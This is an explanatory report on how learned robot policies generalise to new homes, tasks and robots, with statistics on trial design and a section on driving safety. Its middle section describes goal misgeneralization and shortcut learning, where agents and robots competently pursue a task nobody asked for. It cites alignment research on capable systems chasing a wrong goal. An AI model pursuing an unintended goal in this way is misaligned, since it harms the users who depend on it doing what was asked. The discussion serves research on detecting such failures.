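| Item in a drawer | Picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in, closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in a basket | Picking up a garment, getting it into or onto the basket, getting it fully inside | 3 |
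| Making a bed | Straightening the blanket, placing two pillows, and doing each neatly | 5 |

The results are progress scores, the share of available points that the robot earned. A robot that puts three of the four dishes in the sink and ignores the fourth scores 75%. If it handled each dish correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would score about 90% on average but clear all four dishes in only 66% of trials.

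Most of the comparisons took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which the team could reset and reuse. For the final test, the team ran the first three chores in three real homes, with ten trials of each chore in each home. The robots made consistent progress in every home on chores that often took two to five minutes. Their scores were similar to those from the mock rooms, which is useful because the more detailed experiments all used mock rooms.

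The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for them to open. An arm could block the camera's view of the spill the robot was supposed to wipe. A robot putting items away sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

### A control trained on the test rooms

To find out how much the unfamiliar rooms lowered the scores, Black and colleagues trained a control model on the same mixture of data plus recordings from the test rooms, then ran both models in those rooms. The difference between their scores is the cleanest measure of the lab-to-field gap in any of the home trials, because the rooms, chores, robots and scoring are identical. A sticky drawer, for example, lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect and leaves the benefit of having trained in that room.

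The team measured this gap for models trained on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each model was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so models with more locations had fewer examples from each. Average scores on the four chores generally rose with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations scored about as well as the control.

"About as well" is only a rough comparison, though, because the standard evaluation used 40 trials per model. If scores in single trials typically differ from the average by 30 points (an assumed figure), the difference between two models' averages is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a 30-point gap but weak evidence against a 5-point gap.

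A small gap does not make the robot reliable. In their review of robot abilities, Rivière and Denain of the research group Epoch AI note that π0.5 often failed on its first try.

Black and colleagues also trained one model only on the mobile-robot data from the 104 locations, without the other robots' data or the web data, and another only on data from the test rooms. Both did much worse than the model trained on the full mixture, so these recordings were not enough on their own, even when they came from the test rooms.

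### Removing one source of data at a time

Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.5* (2025), gives figures for a simpler test. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot was told which of five objects to move to a drawer or a sink. The team placed that object farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time.

The table shows, in percent, how often each version of the model moved the right object to the right place and, in brackets, how often it chose the right object.

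| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 (86) | 94 (94) |
| Without web data | 82 (86) | 74 (80) |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67 (74) | 49 (67) |
| Without fixed arms in many homes | 57 (66) | 31 (33) |

Physical Intelligence labels the right-hand column "OOD", for out-of-distribution. The label refers to the objects, which were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles. The robot had to move one object into a drawer, which is much easier than clearing a counter or making a bed, so the 94% is not π0.5's success rate on household chores in new homes.

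The two columns differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the full model's higher score on new objects also doesn't show that novelty helped. The familiar objects included plates and cutting boards that had to go in the sink, while all the new ones went into a drawer. Comparing models within the same column is safer. Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but raised success with new ones by 20 points, presumably because the web contains many labelled pictures of objects such as funnels and goggles.

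The recordings from fixed arms mattered most. These arms are lighter than the mobile robots, so the company could place them in a wider range of homes. Without their data, success with new objects fell from 94% to 31%, even though the model was still trained on all the mobile-robot data. On the four full chores, removing either source of data from other robots also lowered scores significantly, while removing web data had no clear effect.

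Web data helped the model choose its next subtask. The robot scored slightly lower when a human expert chose the subtasks instead of π0.5, and lowest when GPT-4 chose them from a list of common subtasks. GPT-4 is far behind current language models, so its result is weak evidence of how well a newer one would plan.

### π0.7 in new kitchens and on a new arm

A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each a series of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate model π0.6, though this measure gives credit for partly completed scenarios.

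The team also had π0.7 fold shirts with UR5e industrial arms, although none of the laundry-folding recordings in its training data came from those arms. Most of the recordings came from light arms, and their human operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 used a vertical grasp, which better suits the position of those arms, so it did more than replay the movements in its data.

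For comparison, ten experienced operators steered the UR5e arms by hand. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, and they got no warm-up. Each made three attempts. Success meant earning every available point, and the operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7. The operators' average progress was somewhat higher, at 90.9% against 85.6%.

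Skilled operators also failed about one time in five, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the arms and the task. But with only 30 human attempts, a measured success rate of about 80% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 63% to 90%, so the operators could be noticeably better or worse than the policy. They would probably also improve with practice.

Some of the tasks were also new. The robot data contained no recordings of loading an air fryer or toasting a bagel, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside data sets. The robot failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but could do it when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model on those spoken instructions, which let the robot do about as well without a person guiding it.

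Across the experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks the model had seen and 60–80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They acknowledge that they can't always tell which tasks are new. They kept their own generalisation trials out of the training data, but a collection this large may contain a similar action under another name. There is less doubt about rooms, because a developer can check whether it has ever recorded in a particular kitchen.

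### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure published a larger and stricter test in September 2026. Its humanoids, running a model called Helix 2.5, attempted one chore with towels, one with toys and one with beds in 30 rented homes. Figure gave no partial credit, so a robot that put away all but one toy failed. It also counted any safety intervention as a failure.

| Chore | Successes | Rate | 95% interval, if trials are independent |
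|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 54–70% |
| Toys | 56 of 140 | 40% | 32–48% |
| Beds | 94 of 140 | 67% | 59–75% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% | 52–61% |
| All three, without pretraining on human behaviour | 35 of 420 | 8% | 6–11% |

The robots did familiar chores in new homes with new objects. The trials therefore do not show how Helix 2.5 would handle an unfamiliar chore, such as watering plants.

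The version of the model in the last row was not pretrained on recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded about one-seventh as often. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company now gathers such recordings for Helix by paying people in more than 100 countries to film themselves cooking, cleaning and working. Its app receives 30 minutes of video every second, and Figure reports that each 1,000 hours covers 116 different environments. That is much more varied than a laboratory, although π0.5's 400 hours of mobile-robot data came from about 100 homes, which is more environments per hour.

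The toy chore was clearly harder than the other two. The five-point difference between towels and beds could easily be chance. The overall rate of 56% gives each chore equal weight, so it would be lower in a household that needed the toy chore done more often than the others.

### How precise is 56%?

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured over n independent trials is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

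With p = 0.564 and n = 420, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, which gives the range of 52–61% in the table. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, as 420 trials in 420 randomly chosen homes would be.

Figure's trials came from 30 homes, or 14 per home if they were spread evenly. Trials in the same home resemble one another. If a bed stands in a corner where the robot cannot reach the far side, the robot may fail every time it tries to make that bed, and the fourth failure reveals little that the first did not. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect,

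D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of trials per home, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results are within a home. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same outcome. The margin of error grows by a factor of √D, so the 420 trials give only as much information as 420/D independent ones.

| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval |
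|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39–74% |

Calculating ρ, the correlation between trials in the same home, requires the results for each home, not just the totals. It is unlikely to be 0, because the home surely matters. It is also unlikely to be 1, because a robot that succeeds at 67% of bed trials and 40% of toy trials is not getting the same result in every trial in a given home. A ρ between 0.1 and 0.3 seems a reasonable guess, which would make the margin of error seven to ten points instead of five.

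The 48-point difference between the two versions of Helix 2.5 is too large for clustering to explain. Even with ρ at 1 for both, the margin of error is about 20 points, so pretraining on human behaviour clearly helped.

When results within a home are correlated, developers learn more about performance in homes generally by adding homes than by repeating trials in the same ones. Suppose the correlation between trials in the same home, ρ, is 0.3. If Figure doubles the trials in each of its 30 homes from 14 to 28, the equivalent number of independent trials rises only from 86 to 92. If it instead runs 14 trials in each of 60 homes, that number doubles to 171. The problem is more serious for π0.5, whose final test used three real homes, and for π0.7, which had six unfamiliar rooms. Many repeats in three homes measure performance in those homes precisely but leave performance in other homes uncertain.

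The intervals apply only to homes like the 30 that Figure used, because no formula corrects for how a developer selects homes. Rented homes may have less clutter than homes where a family has lived for ten years, and a company may avoid homes with narrow stairs or large dogs.

### Which trials measure a drop

Measuring how much a model's success rate drops in new homes requires a matching score under familiar conditions, and most home trials don't have one.

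| Trial | What was new | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 in mock rooms | Rooms and objects | The same recipe plus data from those rooms | A drop, close to zero |
| π0.5 in real homes | Homes and objects | Mock rooms, which were also new | A level |
| π0.7 in kitchens and bedrooms | Rooms and instructions | Earlier models | A level |
| π0.7 folding shirts on the UR5e | Pairing of task and robot | Experienced human operators | A level, close to theirs |
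| Helix 2.5 in rented homes | Homes and objects | The same model without human pretraining | A level |

Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of its trials, but the totals don't show how many of those failures happened because the homes were unfamiliar. Figure could find out by copying Physical Intelligence's control. It would add demonstrations from some of the 30 homes to the training data and test the new model in those same homes. If that model also succeeded about 56% of the time, the chores themselves would be the problem, and the company should work on its robots' dexterity and recovery from mistakes. If it succeeded 95% of the time, unfamiliarity would explain most of the failures, and recordings from more homes might prevent them.

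Ai and colleagues' figures, above 90% for seen tasks and 60–80% for unseen ones, look more like a drop, but the two groups contain different tasks. Operating an unfamiliar air fryer may be harder than folding a shirt, even for a model that has practised both. Task differences also complicate their shirt-folding result. Physical Intelligence has reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts on the robots it trained on, but those robots had to take each item out of a basket and stack it afterwards, whereas in the UR5e test the shirt started flat on the table.

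DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed its quality check. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 62% of its towel trials. This 37-point difference does not measure the lab-to-field gap, because the robots, tasks and scoring rules differed as well as the setting (a laundry business versus a stranger's home).

### Which chores and factory jobs have shown transfer

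The DYNA figures come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, Epoch AI, February 2026). Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks, assessing how reliable, fast and costly the best robot was at each and whether it had worked with new objects or in new places. They call this last property "transfer" and advise readers not to assume it unless a developer has demonstrated it. Their ratings run from "early research stage" through "significant limits in lab" and "validated in lab" to pilot and production deployment.

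Of the six household tasks, only laundry folding and bedroom tidying had good evidence of transfer to homes that were not in the training data. The last column also includes later trials.

| Household task | Rating in February 2026 | Transfer shown by then | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | π0.6 folded 50 new items in a new home; DYNA's robots folded in several new places | π0.7 folded shirts on a new robot; Helix 2.5 did 62% of towel trials in new homes |
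| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 in new homes | Helix 2.5 did 67% of bed trials and 40% of toy trials in new homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Some wiping and putting away in new homes | π0.7 followed series of instructions in four new kitchens |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | None | π0.7 took a bag out of an indoor bin and fitted a new one |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | None | None in these trials |
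| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | None | π0.7 loaded an air fryer and toasted a bagel with coaching |

The later trials change the review's findings most for kitchens and appliances. In February, robots had shown only limited use of appliances other than dishwashers. Two months later, π0.7 operated an air fryer, which was absent from its robot data. This is still far from the cooking task that Rivière and Denain defined, which requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. At the time of the review, no robot had been shown removing a bag from an indoor trash bin. π0.7 has since done this, but it had trained on that job, and it left the old bag on the floor instead of closing it and carrying it outside.

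Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market even at around $20,000. Helix 2.5's overall success rate on laundry and tidying is well below that threshold, as is the top of its widest interval, 74%. Some of its failures may have been near misses that an owner would forgive, such as one toy left on the rug. An owner would be less forgiving of failures that needed a safety intervention, but a single success rate does not distinguish the two kinds. Companies can also use remote operators to compensate for unreliable robots, as Loki Robotics did when its cleaning robots encountered unusual situations.

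There was less evidence of transfer in industrial tasks, although one of them, warehouse picking, was the most mature manipulation task in the review. Warehouse robots such as Amazon's Vulcan pick thousands of kinds of item, and roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put their reliability above 99%. These robots cope with new objects but rarely encounter new surroundings, because the warehouse is built around them. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item.

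The other four industrial tasks were connecting cables inside a computer, assembling flat-pack furniture, inserting small objects and sorting packages. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, but the company did not show it handling other types or sizes. In a Physical Intelligence demonstration, a robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with keys. It turned each key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that it had trained on those locks. A robot at Berkeley held shelf planks in place while a person drove the screws, but it had never been tested on other furniture.

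None of the later home trials fills these gaps. π0.7 ran on an industrial arm, but the task was folding a shirt. Factories can often manage without transfer to new settings, but Rivière and Denain point out that construction sites need it because they change constantly.

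## Whether robots fail at the task or pursue the wrong one

Helix 2.5 failed in 44% of its trials in rented homes, but that figure does not show how the robots failed. A robot told to put a carrot on a plate scores zero whether it drops the carrot or puts a spoon on the plate instead.

When conditions differ from those in training (distribution shift), a robot may attempt the right task but fumble, freeze or drop an object, or it may smoothly complete a task that nobody asked for. AI safety researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization, because the system's skills carry over to the new situation but the goal its designers intended does not.

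### Why the difference matters

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent system poses only a risk of accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Wrong-goal failures can also be harder to notice. A frozen robot plainly needs help, but one that throws out the wrong papers looks as if it is working normally. For today's household chores, though, fumbling is often more dangerous, because dropping a pan of hot oil can injure someone, while putting the wrong tin in a basket does no damage.

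Better control should reduce failed attempts, but it should also make a robot that pursues the wrong task more likely to complete it. Suppose a robot goes for the right object in 70% of trials and the wrong one in 30%, and completes half of whatever it attempts. It then does the right task in 35% of trials and a wrong one in 15%. If better control lets it complete 90% of its attempts, it does the right task in 63% of trials and a wrong one in 27%, nearly twice as often as before.

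*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar argument about systems that plan using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of how desirable each result is. A better model of the world should reduce mistakes in carrying out a task, but if the model of what is desirable is biased, it also makes the system better at reaching the wrong result.

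### Goal misgeneralization in simulated agents

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate experimentally that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. One of their demonstrations used a simple video game called CoinRun, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin, and the agent's behaviour fitted the goal of moving right. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

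An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Its score is therefore little evidence that it was looking for the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition covers a system that can still do the intended task in a new situation but behaves as though it were doing a different task well. An ability counts if a little more training or a better prompt would bring it out. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

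One of their experiments produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and incurred very little penalty.

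Shah and colleagues also found the effect in a language model that had learned a task from examples in its prompt, without any reward, which makes this case closer to robots trained on demonstrations. Each of the ten examples was a sum with two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. The researchers note that they designed many of the cases they report to produce the failure, so these cases show that it can happen but not how often.

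### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Most VLAs learn by imitation, and researchers had already described a related fault in imitation learning. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a policy that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very accurately, the policy learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

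"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether extra information can make a policy that imitates an expert perform worse. In several control tasks, including the video game Pong, a symbol added to each image showed the player's previous action. A policy trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. The paper also cites earlier results from a driving simulator, where a policy that received the car's recent path matched recorded driving better than one that did not, but averaged 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. Many robot policies, including π0.7, also receive some history, so good predictions on recorded demonstrations are weak evidence that a policy has learned the right cues.

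Causal confusion can cause either kind of failure. The car that never brakes is failing at its task, since it is not doing any other task well. A robot that chooses its task from the camera angle instead of the instruction may do the wrong task very well.

### Reaching for the right object and failing

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a robot's aim separately from its execution. Their test suite, INT-ACT, extends SIMPLER to 50 simulated tasks. In each trial, they recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot finished the task. They call the first measure "intention". The table shows results in percent for π0 after fine-tuning on Bridge V2.

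| Condition | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Unfamiliar destination | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Both unfamiliar | 84.7 | 56.9 | 21.5 |
| Distracting objects added | 82.9 | 61.1 | 25.2 |
| Object described indirectly | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Indirect description and distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

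In most rows, the robot went to the right object and then failed. Fang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar conditions impair a VLA's movements much more than its choice of goal. They also found that changing only the object's destination could shift the rate of successful grasps by up to 40%. Changing what the robot sees evidently disturbs movements that should not depend on it.

But the gap between aim and execution was already large on the original tasks, where π0 came close to the right object in 99% of trials but completed the task in fewer than half. Unfamiliar objects to pick up did not lower the success rate. Unfamiliar destinations did, but they included a wheel and a keyboard, which may be harder to place a carrot on.

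The "intention" score is also easy to earn, because the gripper only has to be near the object for a single moment. The original scenes contained only the object and its destination, so a gripper that approached anything it could pick up would score well. Other results give more reason to doubt that the models pursue the right object. When told to put orange juice on a plate with an orange nearby, all four VLAs tested often moved the wrong object, though this count includes objects the arm merely bumped. Another model, SpatialVLA, came close to the right object in 100% of the original trials but in only 17.7% of trials where both the object and the destination were unfamiliar.

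Fine-tuning π0 on reworded instructions fixed its problem of going to the wrong object but did not fully fix its problems carrying out the task. When the test instructions used different verbs, the fine-tuned model came close to the right object as often as before (98.6%), but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%.

### Carrying out the usual task

LIBERO-Plus provides clearer examples of robots doing the wrong task. Rewording the instructions had lowered success only modestly, so Fei and colleagues tested whether the models used the instructions at all by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank one. Its success rate on the Object suite barely changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite. In the Object suite, the images alone must have been enough to identify the task.

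They then kept the scenes in that suite the same but named a different object as the target. Success rates fell to nearly zero across the models. In nearly all the trials they examined, the robot still carried out the original task. For example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put in the butter, and picked up cream cheese when told to pick up milk.

Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, but their detailed results suggest a narrower conclusion, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. With reworded instructions, it scored 99.0% on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite. If it ignored instructions, rewording them should not have affected its Goal score so much. The model seems to rely on the scene when the scene is enough to identify the task, and to use the instruction more when it is not.

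Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found the same behaviour in policies trained on much more data. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanied the right action in training but does not determine it. In simulation, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

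The researchers then reproduced the effect on a physical robot. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first, because it had learned to choose the task by the camera position.

They explain this by the way large robot data sets are assembled, from many smaller ones that each cover a few tasks and a few camera positions. Let u be something that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v something that should not, such as the viewpoint. For a collection made of two equal parts that share no values of u or v, the normalised mutual information between them is

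Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

Ī is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the instruction and 1 if it reveals it completely. C is the total variety of instructions and viewpoints within the two parts, measured as entropy in bits. If each part has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, as in the π0 experiment. If each part has eight equally common instructions and eight equally common viewpoints, C is 12 and Ī falls to 0.25.

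Even then, the viewpoint shows which part a recording came from and so rules out half the instructions. This cue disappears if both parts have the same mix of either viewpoints or instructions. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend overlap between data sets as well as variety within them.

### What MESA's two scores show

Robots can easily succeed in LIBERO's scenes without using the instruction. *MESA* avoids this by placing several objects and destinations in every simulated scene, so the robot could do more than one familiar task. After a failed trial, the software checks whether the robot completed a different one. For example, if the instruction is to put an orange in a basket, putting an apple in the basket or the orange in a bowl counts as completing a different task.

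*MESA* reports the success rate S and a language-following rate,

L = S / (S + D),

where D is the share of trials in which the robot completed another task. On two-armed tasks with new categories of object, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 had a success rate of 26.1% and a language-following rate of 55.6%. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that the robot chose the right target but failed in 29.5% of trials, and did not follow the instruction in the remaining 44.4%. That is a mistake, because L is a share of the trials in which the robot completed some task, not of all trials. Solving for D gives

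D = S × (1/L − 1) = 26.1% × (1/0.556 − 1) ≈ 21%.

GR00T therefore did the requested task in about 26% of trials, another task in 21%, and neither in 53%. The table gives the same breakdown, in percent, for two more models. One of these, GPT-6.1-Sol, is a general-purpose language model that controlled the arms through ready-made commands. It had no training on *MESA*'s tasks, so the term "familiar" applies only to the other two models.

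| Model and objects | Requested task | Another task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, familiar | 47 | 7 | 46 |
| GR00T N1.6, new categories | 26 | 21 | 53 |
| π0.5, familiar | 69 | 5 | 26 |
| π0.5, new categories | 19 | 46 | 35 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, familiar | 41 | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, new categories | 52 | 14 | 34 |

With familiar objects, π0.5 rarely completed the wrong task. With new object categories, its success rate fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of trials in which it completed the wrong task rose by 41. Wrong-task completions therefore replaced most of the lost successes. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tasks differ, but with 50 trials per task, the shift is far too large to be chance. π0.5 was also the most successful model on familiar tasks, and it completed the wrong task more than twice as often as GR00T on new ones. This fits the prediction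 that better control also makes a robot better at doing the wrong thing, although the two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-6.1-Sol had nearly the opposite problem. It coped well with unfamiliar objects but completed only 26.5% of handoffs between the arms and 13.1% of tasks with moving parts such as doors. At least on those tasks, its failures are more often failures of execution.

*MESA* cannot further divide the 53% of trials in which GR00T completed neither kind of task. These include trials in which it reached for the right object and dropped it, as well as any in which it reached for the wrong object and dropped that, or wandered without a clear target. A wrong-goal failure is therefore counted only if the robot is skilled enough to finish the wrong task.

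The 21% is ambiguous too. On the project page for *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe policies that had learned to pick up a red bell pepper but had difficulty identifying a green one. Some picked up a mango. These policies may be following the instruction as well as they can but not recognising the pepper. In another example, a tomato that had always been on the left in training was now on the right, and every policy except π0.5 picked up a different object on the left. The policies could recognise the tomato when it was on the left, so this looks more like a tendency to reach for the usual place than a failure to recognise tomatoes.

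### Is a memorised motion a goal?

Calling these failures "wrong goals" may be inaccurate, because an arm that puts soup in a basket whatever the instruction may just be replaying a memorised movement. The earlier tests on LIBERO support this, since the arm often reached for an object's old position and π0 rarely succeeded from a new starting pose. A system that was trying to get the soup into the basket should have adjusted to these changes.

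Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to draw the distinction. Let τ be the path that a system takes in the new situation. They compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) with p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal R, averaged over the possible goals. The second is the probability of the path if the system is following some fixed rule d with no goal behind it, averaged over the possible rules. The weights η are the plausibility of each goal or rule before the path is observed. The system's goal has misgeneralized if the system gets low reward and the first probability is larger than the second on average.

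Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid of squares. A policy that walked to the goal's old location, wherever the goal now was, had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. By this standard, many of the LIBERO failures look like habits. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so it can't directly determine whether a robot arm with cameras is pursuing a goal.

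Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a habit can still count as pursuing the wrong task, because only the behaviour and the retained ability matter. LIBERO-Plus provides some evidence of that ability, since the robot ignored butter in the soup scene but had been trained to pick it up in another scene. The result for the user is also the same whether a robot throws away the wrong object out of habit or in pursuit of a goal.

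*MESA* provides better evidence that a robot completing the wrong task is doing more than repeating a motion. Each of its test scenes has a different layout and different distracting objects, so π0.5 could hardly have completed the wrong task in 46% of trials by replaying one fixed movement. It must have located objects and adapted its movements to them, though it is still unclear whether it was pursuing a familiar goal or misidentifying an unfamiliar object.

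The objection does weaken predictions about more capable robots. A robot acting out of habit fails once the scene changes enough, and it won't look for another way to get the same result. Its habits are therefore poor evidence that a more skilled robot would work around obstacles to reach a wrong goal.

### Blocking the usual route

An experiment could separate these explanations by naming a new target and changing the scene so that the usual movement no longer works. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun to test whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it was just moving right.

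For a robot arm trained to put soup in a basket and now told to put in butter, the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Change to the scene | Memorised motion | Pursuit of the old target | Right target, poor execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light barrier blocks the usual route | Pushes into the barrier or stops | Goes around it to the soup | Goes around it towards the butter, then may fumble |
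| The soup is in a new place | Reaches for its old place | Reaches for its new place | Reaches for the butter |
| The arm starts on the other side | Moves in the wrong direction | Still reaches the soup | Reaches towards the butter |

The experiment would need two controls. The researchers should test the original instruction with the same barrier in place, because a policy that can't get around the barrier would stop there whatever its target. They should also check that the robot can pick up the butter when nothing else is on the table. Otherwise, a failure to fetch it might only show that butter is hard to grasp.

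Detecting misrecognition requires a different test, which keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. If a robot picks up the mango when told to fetch a pepper, a leek or an invented object, the instruction is having little effect. If it picks up the mango only when told to fetch a pepper, it has probably mistaken the mango for a pepper.

LIBERO-Plus already contains most of what the barrier test needs. Its software can add objects, move targets and change the arm's starting pose, but Fei and colleagues left the rest of the scene unchanged when they named a new target. Combining those changes in simulation would take little effort. A physical version with a foam barrier could start with the few scenes in which a policy most reliably carries out the old task.

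## Rare situations in automated driving

Figure's home trials consisted of 420 attempts at three chores. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its published safety data. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any learned robots in open use, and that record includes events that a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss. Driving is also a favourable case for robots, because a robotaxi does one task and, according to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance.

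### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few common situations, such as following another car or waiting at a red light. The rest consists of many different rare ones, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from most to least frequent.

Cars regularly meet rare situations because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It then meets a rare situation about every 1,000 miles. If the developer has recorded 5 million miles of driving, the chance that the recordings contain no example of a given kind is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The car will therefore meet a kind of situation missing from the recordings about every 1,650 miles.

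These figures are invented, and they make the problem look easier than it is. In this example, 100 million miles of recordings would include nearly all of the 10,000 kinds of situation. Real situations vary enormously in frequency. Some happen once every 10 million miles and others once every billion, so more data keeps reducing the unfamiliar share of driving but doesn't eliminate it.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

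Deaths are rare enough that even a dangerous car could drive a long way without one. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a developer needs n to be so large that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

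(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, F, was 0.0000000109. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this would take ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) miles of driving without a death. For such a small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the distance is about 3/F, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

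That requirement assumes nobody dies. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate similar to human drivers' to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first threshold, but its record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a San Francisco red light, killing someone in one of them and pushing that car into an empty, stationary Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). This death counts like any other in the formula, although the Waymo could hardly have prevented it.

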